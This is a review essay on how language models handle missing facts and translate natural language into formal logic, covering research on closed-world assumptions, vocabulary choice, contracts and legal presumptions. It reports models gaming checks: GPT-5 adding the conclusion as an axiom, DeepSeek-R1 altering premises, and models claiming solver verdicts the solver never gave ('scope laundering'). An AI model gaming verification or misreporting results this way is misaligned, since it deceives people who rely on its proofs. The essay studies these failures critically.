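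That objection is weaker for the real documents that Min and colleagues used. Some questions are about whether the warnings section of a drug's label contains a certain phrase. In one version, the model sees only the "Highlights" at the top of the label, which include a notice that they do not contain everything needed to use the drug. With the plain prompt, Haiku still concluded in 81 percent of cases that the phrase was absent from the warnings section. Qwen never did, and Gemma almost never did. An unjustified "no" could matter a great deal to a doctor checking whether a label warns about kidney problems.

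### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Most models tested by Belardinelli and colleagues treated missing facts as false too rarely, while those tested by Min and colleagues did so too often. The two studies had no models in common, which might partly explain the contrast, but there are also contrasts within each study.

In the main test by Belardinelli and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to answer "false" for about half of the missing facts whose predicates were on the list. In another test, it had to combine a source that was complete for certain predicates with one known to be partial. It treated a gap in an incomplete source as proof of falsehood in 30 percent of the relevant cases and made the opposite mistake in only 5 percent.

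Min and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between two models given the same documents. In some questions, they asked whether a phrase appeared in any title in two volumes of conference proceedings, and the prompt included the rule for when to answer "no". Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" every time, even when given the complete index of both volumes. Gemma-4-12B answered "no" almost every time, even when given only some of the titles. Neither model distinguished complete lists from partial ones. Yet on the synthetic pairs, with the same rule in the prompt, Qwen wrongly answered "no" more often than it wrongly answered "unknown".

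The direction of the error in these results seems to depend on how the material presents the gap. The results do not fit the idea that language models have a built-in closed-world or open-world assumption. Belardinelli and colleagues present a rule with a condition that nobody has confirmed. The unconfirmed approval for Service F readily suggests the answer "unknown", while answering "false" also requires looking up the target predicate on a list. Min and colleagues present a list of titles without the one in the question. The missing title readily suggests the answer "no", while answering "unknown" also requires considering what kind of list it is. In both cases, a model that skipped the check for completeness would reach the wrong answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

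Another result from Min and colleagues supports part of it. They asked the models to write down what the question covers, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence is complete for the question. When the final judgment was wrong, the earliest mistake was most often in the description of the evidence, before the models had any rule to apply. This was true of 50 percent of Qwen's errors, 45 percent of Haiku's and 72 percent of Gemma's.

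It is less clear how far these problems affect the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got perfect scores on small, similarly sized synthetic programs with named readings of "not", which shows that a frontier model can follow a convention once someone states it. Belardinelli and colleagues tested only models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, but one of those was almost perfect, so current frontier models would probably follow a declared list of complete predicates as well. For sources whose completeness is only implied, Min and colleagues tested only smaller models, so it remains unclear whether a frontier model would detect that a highlights digest leaves things out.

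## Choices of vocabulary and premises made by the translator

A language model can handle missing facts correctly and still produce a formalization that gives the wrong answer. It also has to choose predicates and their meanings, and if the solver fails to find a proof, it may add premises that are not in the text. The formal language puts almost no limits on either choice.

### Signature, labelling and theory

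Brunello and colleagues divide what a translator has to settle into three parts. The signature σ is the list of symbols, that is, the names and predicates that formulas may use. The labelling *L* gives each symbol a meaning in ordinary words. The theory *T* is a set of background statements that the translator takes for granted. Together they form an ontology:

$$\Omega = \langle \sigma, L, T \rangle$$

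A formula is a correct translation of a sentence relative to an ontology if, given the meanings in *L* and the statements in *T*, it is true exactly when the sentence is true. One of their examples is "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B":

```
Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A,B)
```

A reader can identify the signature from this formula, but not the labelling. The name "Cube" suggests that the predicate means "is a cube", but the solver would give the same results if it meant "is a room" or were renamed P1. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example with Lean, a program that checks formal statements and proofs. If a translator turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into the formal statement that there are infinitely many primes, Lean accepts the formal statement as well formed. Since both statements are true, even a complete proof would not reveal the mistake.

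If asked whether A is a tetrahedron, most people would answer no, but the formula does not rule it out. A prover returns "uncertain" unless the theory includes the statement that no cube is a tetrahedron.

If the clinic had recorded in a written labelling that "allergic" means "allergic to penicillin", a translator would have had a reason not to use the predicate for Anna's peanut allergy. But most systems output only a formula, and Brunello and colleagues found no study that evaluates the choice of signature directly. Researchers instead take a correct formula as evidence that the vocabulary was adequate, even though the same vocabulary can be inadequate for the next question.

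### One sentence in three vocabularies

Brunello and colleagues translate "Every student passed some exam" in three ways:

$$\varphi_1 = \forall s\,\big(\text{Student}(s) \rightarrow \exists e\,(\text{Exam}(e) \land \text{Passed}(s,e))\big)$$

$$\varphi_2 = \forall s\,\big(\text{Student}(s) \rightarrow \text{PassedSomeExam}(s)\big)$$

$$\varphi_3 = \forall s\,\big(\text{Student}(s) \rightarrow \exists e\,\exists m\,(\text{Exam}(e) \land \text{Grade}(s,e,m) \land \text{Sufficient}(m))\big)$$

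In the first, passing is a relation between a student and an exam. The second has a single predicate for having passed some exam or other, so exams are not things that a formula can mention. In the third, a student passes by getting a sufficient grade. All three are reasonable translations of the sentence, but they differ in which later questions they can express:

| Later question | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
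|---|---|---|---|
| Did Mary pass an exam? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did Mary pass the logic exam? | yes | no | yes |
| What grade did Mary get in logic? | no | no | yes |
| Did Tom fail logic, or did he not sit the exam? | no | no | yes |
| Did Tom pass first aid, which has no grades? | yes | no | no |

The third vocabulary is the most detailed, but it can't express the last question. It has no way to represent passing an exam without specifying a grade, so a translator would have to invent a grade for Tom.

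A translator can add predicates later, but must connect them to the old ones. Suppose the translator has used the second vocabulary, and the next sentence is "Mary, a visiting researcher, passed the logic exam." The translator adds a predicate and writes PassedLogic(mary). If someone then asks whether Mary has passed any exam, the answer should be yes. But no formula connects PassedLogic with PassedSomeExam, so a classical prover returns "uncertain", and a logic program that treats whatever it cannot derive as false returns "no".

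Language models sometimes fail to link related predicates when they translate a question into logic. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compares two translations of a puzzle about a wild turkey called Tom. One uses the same kind of predicate throughout, such as EasternWildTurkey(x), and the prover correctly returns "true". The other introduces a predicate WildTurkeyType without linking it to WildTurkey, and the prover returns "uncertain".

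One remedy is to have the model list its predicates before it writes any formulas. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), this improved the match between the listed predicates and those in the final formulas by 16 percent on unfamiliar data. Listing predicates first makes the vocabulary more consistent, but it can still be too coarse, as in φ₂.

### Adding premises to get a proof

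A translator also decides which premises the solver receives. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether language models misuse this freedom. They gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had several English premises and a conclusion to judge. The models translated the premises into Lean axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks every step of the proof, but it does not check whether the axioms match the English premises. A model could therefore "prove" any conclusion by adding it as an axiom.

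Kim and colleagues use the term formalization gaming for translation errors that let a proof succeed when it would fail under a faithful translation. The definition depends on the error's effect, so it requires no claim about what the model intended.

When the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models could choose their answer, they reported "uncertain" in 27 to 43 percent of cases, and 94 to 98 percent of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. In other runs, the researchers told the models to prove a given answer, whether or not it was correct, and the models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases. In seven problems, the English premises were contradictory, so even a faithful translation could prove both answers.

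Adding a hint to the prompt that "a straightforward literal translation of the premises may not be sufficient" made unfaithful translations more common. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs. It attributed 17 of the 49 wrong answers given with the hint to unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of the 75 given without it.

They then split the task into two stages. The first produced only the axioms and the statement to prove. The second received these with an instruction not to change them and had to supply the proof. You might expect this to prevent gaming, since a model that has not started on the proof has less reason to adjust the axioms. But GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. After excluding two from faulty problems, Kim and colleagues classified the other 105:

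| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A statement with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms in response to failed proofs. It added them in 88 problems, and in 73 of these it did so in some runs but not others. On those 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have contributed, because the second stage could not send a poor translation back for correction.

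Accuracy also fell. In one of the two sets of problems, the correct answer is sometimes "uncertain". Over three runs of these problems, GPT-5 wrongly gave a definite answer 13 times when it worked in one pass and 90 times when it worked in two stages.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises.

### Case 177

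One problem shows the difference between the two models. One of its premises is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion to judge is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the expected answer is "true".

The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so the proof needs a rule that connects them. If an event was held in a place and a country won the most medals in that place, then the country won the most medals at that event:

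$$\text{heldIn}(e, p) \land \text{wonAt}(c, p) \rightarrow \text{wonAt}(c, e)$$

People apply such a rule without noticing it, and the problem does not include it.

GPT-5 kept the distinction, translating the premise as "the US won the most medals in the location Tokyo" and the conclusion as "the US won the most medals in the event LastOlympics". In the second stage, it could not derive the conclusion from the premise. Instead of adding the connecting rule, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. GPT-5 still gave "uncertain" as its final answer and acknowledged that the axiom was not legitimate.

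DeepSeek-R1 removed the distinction during translation. It wrote the premise as "the US won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used it anyway. The proof took one step, and the model answered "true".

Scoring only the answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong. Comparing the two stages would reveal GPT-5's extra axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's altered premise, because DeepSeek-R1's axioms never changed. Claude Opus 4.5, which Kim and colleagues used to judge faithfulness, also missed the altered premise, as well as a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of Claude's judgments by hand and found six errors it had missed.

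The connecting rule can also lead to a false conclusion. Tokyo hosted the 1964 Olympics too, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States. If someone added that the 1964 games were held in Tokyo, the rule would imply that the United States won the most medals at those games. "In Tokyo" in the premise means "at the recent games in Tokyo", and a more careful translation would have included the date.

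Systems that ask for revisions until a formalization runs can also change its meaning without anyone deciding to. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the tool unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps but on 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, Lean rejected the translation because the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't fit, and the tool corrected the error while revising the translation until Lean accepted it. The prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback from Lean greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the gain came from translations that failed the paper's test of meaning.

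### Contracts under strict entailment

Everyday texts leave out many connecting rules like the one in Case 177. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters in law. It used ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a clause with a statement, and the original annotators had labelled the statement as entailed by the clause, contradicted by it, or neutral. The paper relabelled 400 items by strict logic, counting a statement as entailed or contradicted only if the clause alone proved or refuted it, and as neutral otherwise.

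By far the most common change was from "entailed" to "neutral", which affected 71 items. In one of them, the clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer would normally assume that it does, but the clause doesn't establish this.

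Some of the new labels are debatable. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Annotators had to judge whether it follows that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. Wang and colleagues labelled this statement neutral because it requires the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing. Many readers would consider that assumption part of what the words mean. Two trained annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether an item was entailed or neutral.

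### Verdicts that no solver produced

Wang and colleagues then tested five language models on 610 items, which included new versions of some statements with the missing assumption resolved. The models classified the items in several ways. In one, a model read the clause and the statement directly. In another, it translated both into formulas and then judged the formulas itself, with instructions to classify them as the solver would by running it. In a third, the solver Z3 actually computed the result from the model's formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct labels:

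| Model | Model reads the contract | Model judges the formulas | Z3 computes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 percent. All five models did better when they judged the formulas themselves than when Z3 did, even though Z3 makes no mistakes in logic. Broken code is part of the reason. After three rounds of repair, 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7 percent of Llama's were still unusable, and these counted as errors. Without them, DeepSeek's score with Z3 rises to about 59 percent. But Claude had no unusable programs, and its own verdicts were still more accurate than Z3's.

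Another part of the explanation is that the models' answers did not always follow from the formulas. Often a model reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if this were the solver's result, although Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It happened in 15.3 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 52.5 percent with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 percent excluding Qwen's invalid inputs. The models had apparently reasoned informally, using assumptions that were not in the formulas.

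Such a verdict can be correct. If a translation leaves out something stated in the clause, Z3 returns "neutral", while a model using the clause itself may give the right label. This could be why Claude's own verdicts scored higher. But then the formulas do not support the answer, so someone who checks them to learn why a contract prohibits something will not find the reason. The published rates could also understate the problem, because a model that guesses the same label as Z3 has not run the solver either.

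Using Z3 led to fewer conclusions that the text did not support. Models reading the contracts directly labelled a neutral item as entailed in 12.1 to 30.4 percent of all cases, compared with 1.1 to 12.6 percent with Z3. It still happened with Z3 because some translations contained extra axioms. One clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the model's formalization added permissions and obligations that would survive the end of the agreement.

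### Why a ban on added premises would not work

In some fields, translators can prohibit new axioms. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that proves properties of computer programs. It fixes the statement to be proved in advance and rejects any proof that uses an axiom not on an approved list. This works because the program's code and the approved axioms already contain everything a proof needs.

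Everyday arguments can depend on unstated premises. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. If no premises could be added, a prover would return "uncertain" for this argument, for Case 177 and for the 71 relabelled contract items.

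Logic can't separate good added premises from bad ones, because any conclusion follows from any premises once you add the rule "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". The missing premise about umbrellas has this form, but so does "if the weather report predicts rain, you should sell your house", and the solver accepts both. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers reconstructing unstated premises in political arguments, therefore treats entailment as only "a mechanical completeness check". It uses a catalogue of common argument patterns to determine what an annotator may add.

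Language models can also supply premises for whichever result someone requests. Feng and Hunter tell a model whether a claim follows from a premise or contradicts it, and the model writes the steps in between. This suits their purpose of explaining a relationship that human annotators have already identified. If nobody knows the answer yet, the same method could make either answer look well supported.

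This difficulty arises in the studies of both gaming and contracts. Kim and colleagues counted 17 pieces of common knowledge among GPT-5's 105 additions as unfaithful, but admit that these cases are more ambiguous than those where the model added the conclusion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem in legal reasoning is that nobody has settled which assumptions are permissible.

### Supplying missing premises on purpose

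*Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenIKLR, a system that treats adding premises as part of the task. The system first translates the problem into formulas and runs the prover Prover9. If Prover9 cannot prove the conclusion, a language model proposes one to four additional premises, and Prover9 tries again. Once Prover9 finds a proof, the language model checks whether each added premise is true in the real world. If all of them are, OpenIKLR answers "true". Otherwise it starts another round, up to four in total.

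In one example, the premise is that a nail is made of iron, and the question is whether the nail conducts electricity. The model first adds that iron conducts electricity. The proof still fails, because no formula connects the conductivity of a material with that of objects made from it. The model then adds that an object conducts electricity if it is made of a conductive material, and the proof succeeds. Both added premises are sensible, and a reader can inspect them.

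Mo and colleagues tested the system on two existing benchmarks after removing premises that counted as common knowledge. These are the accuracy scores, in percent, on the versions in which 90 percent of the problems were incomplete:

| Benchmark and model | Prover without added premises (LINC) | Chain-of-thought | OpenIKLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LogiEval, DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.7 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
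| Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 | 15.0 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 90.8 |
| FOLIO, GPT-5 | 20.8 | 80.3 | 84.5 |

On 300 Chinese legal cases, OpenIKLR raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 79.3 to 85.6 percent and GPT-5's from 77.5 to 80.9 percent.

The risk comes from the system's prompts, which ask for premises "so that the solver can successfully infer the conclusion as TRUE" but never for premises that would show it to be false. The search starts even when Prover9 has already proved the conclusion false. Any premises that then make the conclusion provable must contradict the original ones, and the proof succeeds only because a contradiction entails everything. The fact check might not catch this, because its instructions are to evaluate each sentence independently.

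The published scores suggest that this bias has a large effect. On the Multi-LogiEval test, the reported accuracy and recall (the share of "yes" questions that a system gets right) fit a set of 699 questions, of which 575 have the answer "yes" and 124 have the answer "no". From this we can work out how many of each kind the models got right:

| System | "Yes" questions right (of 575) | "No" questions right (of 124) |
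|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answering directly | 252 | 114 |
| GPT-5 with OpenIKLR | 416 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 answering directly | 193 | 101 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with OpenIKLR | 399 | 80 |

With OpenIKLR, GPT-5 found many more of the true conclusions, but its errors on the false ones rose from 10 to 72. The overall score still rose because most conclusions in the test were true. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82 percent, more than any system Mo and colleagues tested on this set.

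The fact check is also lenient, since its instructions permit statements that describe a general tendency, "even if the statement allows for exceptions". But the matching formula usually begins with "for all x", which rules out exceptions. A premise like "birds fly" would pass the check as a tendency and then serve as a strict rule in the proof.

Mo and colleagues limit the number of additions by asking for as few premises as possible. This raised overall accuracy, but on FOLIO it often made the premises less reliable. When half of the problems were incomplete, the share of DeepSeek's added premises that were factually accurate fell from 97.5 to 81.6 percent, while the average number of premises fell from 8.4 to 1.9. This is possibly because a single premise has to be more specific to supply everything that is missing. For instance, a sample answer in one prompt includes the premise that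 all episodes of *The Bachelor* air on Monday at 8 pm, in a problem whose conclusion is about a show airing at that time.

Suppose a clinic used such a system to decide whether Anna may receive penicillin. The explicit rule requires proof that she is not allergic, and her record is empty. Asked for a premise that would complete the proof, a model could suggest that patients with no recorded allergy are not allergic. This is true of most patients, so it might well pass the fact check. The proof would then rely on the closed-world assumption again, but as a premise that a reader can see. Asked instead for a premise that rules out penicillin, the model could suggest that no patient may receive it until someone has asked about allergies, which sounds just as reasonable.

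Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, start from the fact that sensible people can hold different background beliefs and so reach opposite conclusions. One of their examples is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the host has not mentioned gifts. For stated premises *S* and a conclusion *c*, they define the probability that *c* is true as the share of people whose own beliefs *L*(*R*), added to *S*, would prove it:

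$$AP(S,c) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathbf{1}[\,S \land L(R) \vdash c\,]\big]$$

Their system uses a language model to generate many sets of beliefs, has a solver draw a conclusion from each, and takes a majority vote. The sets can support either answer, so the search, unlike OpenIKLR's, does not favour "true". A majority vote suits the question about the gift, where the answer depends on what most people expect. It is less suitable for the question about Anna, because her safety depends on whether this clinic asked her about allergies, and other people's beliefs about clinics are poor evidence of that.

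## Whether formal reasoning hides or exposes a wrong assumption

Suppose the clinic's program answers that Anna may receive penicillin, but the nurse wanted to know whether penicillin is safe for her. The answer is then a misaligned inference, because it follows from the formal text but not from what the nurse meant. Unless the nurse notices the problem and asks about allergies, Anna may be given an injection that harms her. So it matters whether a formal language makes the faulty assumption easier or harder to notice, and there are good arguments on both sides.

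### Permission drawn from silence

Many everyday questions are about what someone may do, and the rules often don't cover the case. Suppose a hospital's visiting rules contain nothing about staying overnight, and a father asks whether he may stay with his daughter. A translator can fill the gap with either of these rules:

```
allowed(X) :- not forbidden(X).
forbidden(X) :- not allowed(X).
```

With only the first rule, the program derives that he may stay, because nothing forbids it. With only the second, it derives that he may not. With both, the rules form a loop like the one about the two nurses, and the program does not settle whether he may stay.

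Legal philosophers distinguish weak permission from strong permission. An action is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it, and strongly permitted if some norm expressly allows it. Navarro's *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (2024) traces the distinction to Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963) and to *Normative Systems* (1971) by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. The program's "allowed" is a weak permission. The father probably wants a strong one, because he wants to be sure nobody will send him home at midnight. If the program's output reaches him as "yes, you may stay", he can't tell which kind of permission he has.

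If the hospital later bans overnight stays, a weak permission disappears without conflict, much as Anna's "yes" did when a nurse entered an allergy. An express permission would contradict the ban, and someone would have to decide which one applies.

Navarro criticizes an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that the law has no gaps where it is silent, because whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Navarro replies that if "permitted" means "not prohibited", this principle is a tautology and cannot settle a case. If judges must protect people who do something the law doesn't mention, that duty has to come from a source such as a statute, not from the meaning of "permitted". The first rule above can also be read in two ways, as a harmless definition of "allowed" or as a policy that the hospital never adopted, and the code is the same for both.

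Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished the logic of norms from the logic of norm-propositions, which are statements about what norms exist. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, works out axioms for versions of both. The program's answer to the father is a norm-proposition stating that the hospital's rules contain no ban. It can be true even though nobody has granted him permission.

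Weak permission becomes harder to formalize when duties conflict. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, gives an example based on the Sea Watch 3, a ship that was rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law obliged the ship to help a nearby vessel in distress, while an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in certain waters. In the example, a ship that is permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. Did the Sea Watch 3 have to keep clear? The core of the program looks like this:

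```
must_assist     :- not must_not_assist.
must_not_assist :- not must_assist.
may_refrain     :- not must_assist.
```

There are two stable models, one in which the ship must assist and one in which it must not assist and so may refrain. A solver that accepts only what is true in every stable model derives neither "must assist" nor "may refrain". The third rule was supposed to grant permission whenever the duty to assist cannot be derived, but it fails here because the solver checks the "not" inside each model separately and takes its final answer from both models together. Under the well-founded semantics, all three statements are undefined. Governatori proves that weak permission fails in this way for any such conflict under either semantics.

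If the conflict yields no permission to refrain, the ship may stay in the area. If someone instead treats the conflict as a failure to establish the duty, the permission follows, and a ship that stays breaks the rules. An Italian tribunal later decided that maritime law prevailed in this case, but in the program, the choice of semantics would have settled the matter before any judge considered it.

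### Presumptions in the British Nationality Act

Laws often deal with missing information explicitly. A presumption specifies what to assume until someone shows otherwise, and a burden of proof specifies who has to show it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes in detail how a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog. One of the hardest parts to translate was a presumption about abandoned babies.

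A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having a parent who was a British citizen or settled there "unless the contrary is shown". (The Act presumes that the baby was born in the country too, which the code below leaves out.) With explicit negation, the rule is

```
citizen(X) :- abandoned_newborn(X), not -parent_qualifies(X).
```

The minus sign requires proof that no parent qualifies. If nobody knows who the parents are, there is no such proof, so "not" succeeds and the baby is a citizen. But suppose a translator uses default negation for both:

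```
citizen(X) :- abandoned_newborn(X), not unqualified(X).
unqualified(X) :- not parent_qualifies(X).
```

Now the solver searches for a qualifying parent, finds none, and derives that the parents are unqualified. The condition "not unqualified" fails, so the baby's claim to citizenship fails too. As Sergot and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The second version looks reasonable when written in English as "an abandoned newborn is a citizen unless its parents don't qualify."

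Gelfond and Lifschitz had not yet introduced explicit negation, so the Imperial College group worked around its absence by defining "not born to a qualifying parent" as a positive condition. This required someone to identify both parents and establish that neither was a citizen or settled. The program then asked the user about the parents' status instead of deriving it.

The Act treats missing information differently when the government wants to take citizenship away. Under another section, the Secretary of State may not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. Kowalski shows what happens if a translator writes this as an ordinary rule, "if the Secretary deprives someone of citizenship, the Secretary is satisfied". When a user enters that the Secretary has deprived someone of citizenship, the program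 derives that the Secretary was satisfied, even though the condition was meant to limit the Secretary's power. Kowalski instead adds the condition to every rule that grants the power, so that the program derives that the Secretary has it only after someone establishes that the Secretary is satisfied.

A missing fact therefore helps the abandoned baby but stops the Secretary, so no single convention for missing facts would work for both sections. A translator can get them right only because the Act specifies who has to show what, which the clinic's rule about penicillin does not.

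### A proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the clinic buys software with a machine-checked proof that it never approves penicillin for a patient with a *recorded* allergy. The staff wanted that guarantee for every allergic patient. The proof is correct, but a patient like Anna, whose allergy isn't recorded, can still receive a drug that harms her.

In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) presents a tool for finding mismatches between a request and what was proved, and warns that a proof of something narrower than the request "is worthless but passes every check". Forty years earlier, Sergot and colleagues made the underlying point that mathematicians can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, so laws have to be translated by trial and error.

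In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate a small programming task into logic 30 times. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return –1 if there is no such position. The most common translation, which appeared eight times, accepted –1 as an answer for every list. A correct translation appeared five times. In the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is position 1 (counting from 0), because 0 is smaller than 6. A faulty program that returned –1 for this list still passed the formal check, because it was checked against the wrong formula. A majority vote among the 30 translations would have chosen that same formula.

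Such weak specifications are common. Dai and colleagues cite a study of GPT-5 that examined formal contracts for short Python programs. Of the contracts that raised no false alarms on correct code, only 39.5 percent rejected every faulty version of the program. These programming tasks have clear right answers, and everyday questions may well be harder to specify precisely.

### Choosing a translation for its answer

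If a sentence has several defensible translations, a person who wants a particular answer can try them all and keep the one that gives it. For example, a travel insurance policy might cover treatment abroad unless the traveller had the condition before buying the policy. Suppose the traveller's medical records don't show when the condition began. With default negation, the program derives that the insurer must pay. With explicit negation, it derives no duty to pay until the traveller proves that the condition is new. Both versions are defensible translations of "unless" and run without errors, but the insurer would prefer the second. Someone who sees only the finished program can't tell whether its author tried the other version first.

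Brunello and colleagues make this possibility plausible. They argue that without further information there is no principled reason to prefer one vocabulary over another, so more than one formula can be a correct translation. There is also some evidence that models adjust premises to get a result. GPT-5, for example, added axioms after failed proofs. Those axioms went beyond the text, so a comparison with the original could reveal them, but the insurer's choice would pass such a comparison. That people or models choose between *faithful* translations in this way has been argued but not shown, though they have an obvious motive to do so.

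### How well people check formal text

These mistakes wouldn't matter much if readers caught them. Researchers who work with formal specifications often describe them as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen over time. None of the 25 had tested the claim on people.

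Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 setups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a formal specification of what the blue team's robots had to do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. They received a short introduction and practice questions with feedback, and earned money for each correct answer.

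Participants got 45 percent right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50 percent. Participants did tend to approve, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans. A reader of the clinic's program could make the same mistake by imagining Anna without an allergy, seeing that the answer fits, and never considering that she might have one.

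Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main reason for their mistakes. Participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident even when they were wrong.

Siu and colleagues discuss earlier studies with similar findings. In one, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z did not always reason logically, and fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. A predicate called "allergic" may likewise lead readers to think about allergies when the program only checks for entries. In another study, people trained in temporal logic judged whether a sequence of events matched a formula. They did much better than the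 capture-the-flag participants, but in one round, when the sequence did not match, they were not right significantly more often than wrong.

The experiment by Siu and colleagues shows that even short specifications, in English and with money at stake, were hard to check, and that participants tended to err towards approval. It does not show that people trust formal results more than prose, because participants were not given a prose argument to check, and readers might approve faulty prose just as easily. The task also differs from checking a short logic program, because participants had to consider every route a robot might take.

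In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes specifications for existing code, 17 graduate students who had taken courses on the notation rated 70 pairs of code and specification from 1 to 5. They rated SpecSyn's specifications about as highly as the reference versions, with no statistically significant difference. The ratings show what trained readers think of a specification, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that in one evaluation, automated measures found five faulty specifications that the people who labelled the data had missed. All five faults came from copying and pasting.

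### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

A model that misreads a missing fact may also take the wrong action. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this with a version of their benchmark in which the model had to act on a request. It was supposed to approve the request if the record supported it, deny it if it counted as false, and ask for more information if it was unknown. In 288 of the 960 cases, the record contained no support for the request and the prompt stated that the record was complete for the predicate in question, so the model should have denied the request without asking.

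| Model | Right action, all cases | Asked for information when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.1% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| Mistral Small | 83.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.6% | 45.6% |

Judging by the numbers, these needless requests were practically the only errors that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium made. For Service F, such a model would ask someone about the missing approval even though the prompt had already ruled out deployment. That wastes time, but it usually does less harm than deploying untested software.

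The most dangerous error is to approve a request because an unknown fact was wrongly read as false. The benchmark could hardly have produced this error, because none of its rules has a negated condition. Service F needs approval, so a missing approval can only stop the deployment. Anna's rule requires the absence of an allergy, so if a missing entry is read as "no allergy", she is given the injection. The errors in the table therefore do little harm partly because of how the rules were written, and it would be unwise to expect the same from rules with "unless".

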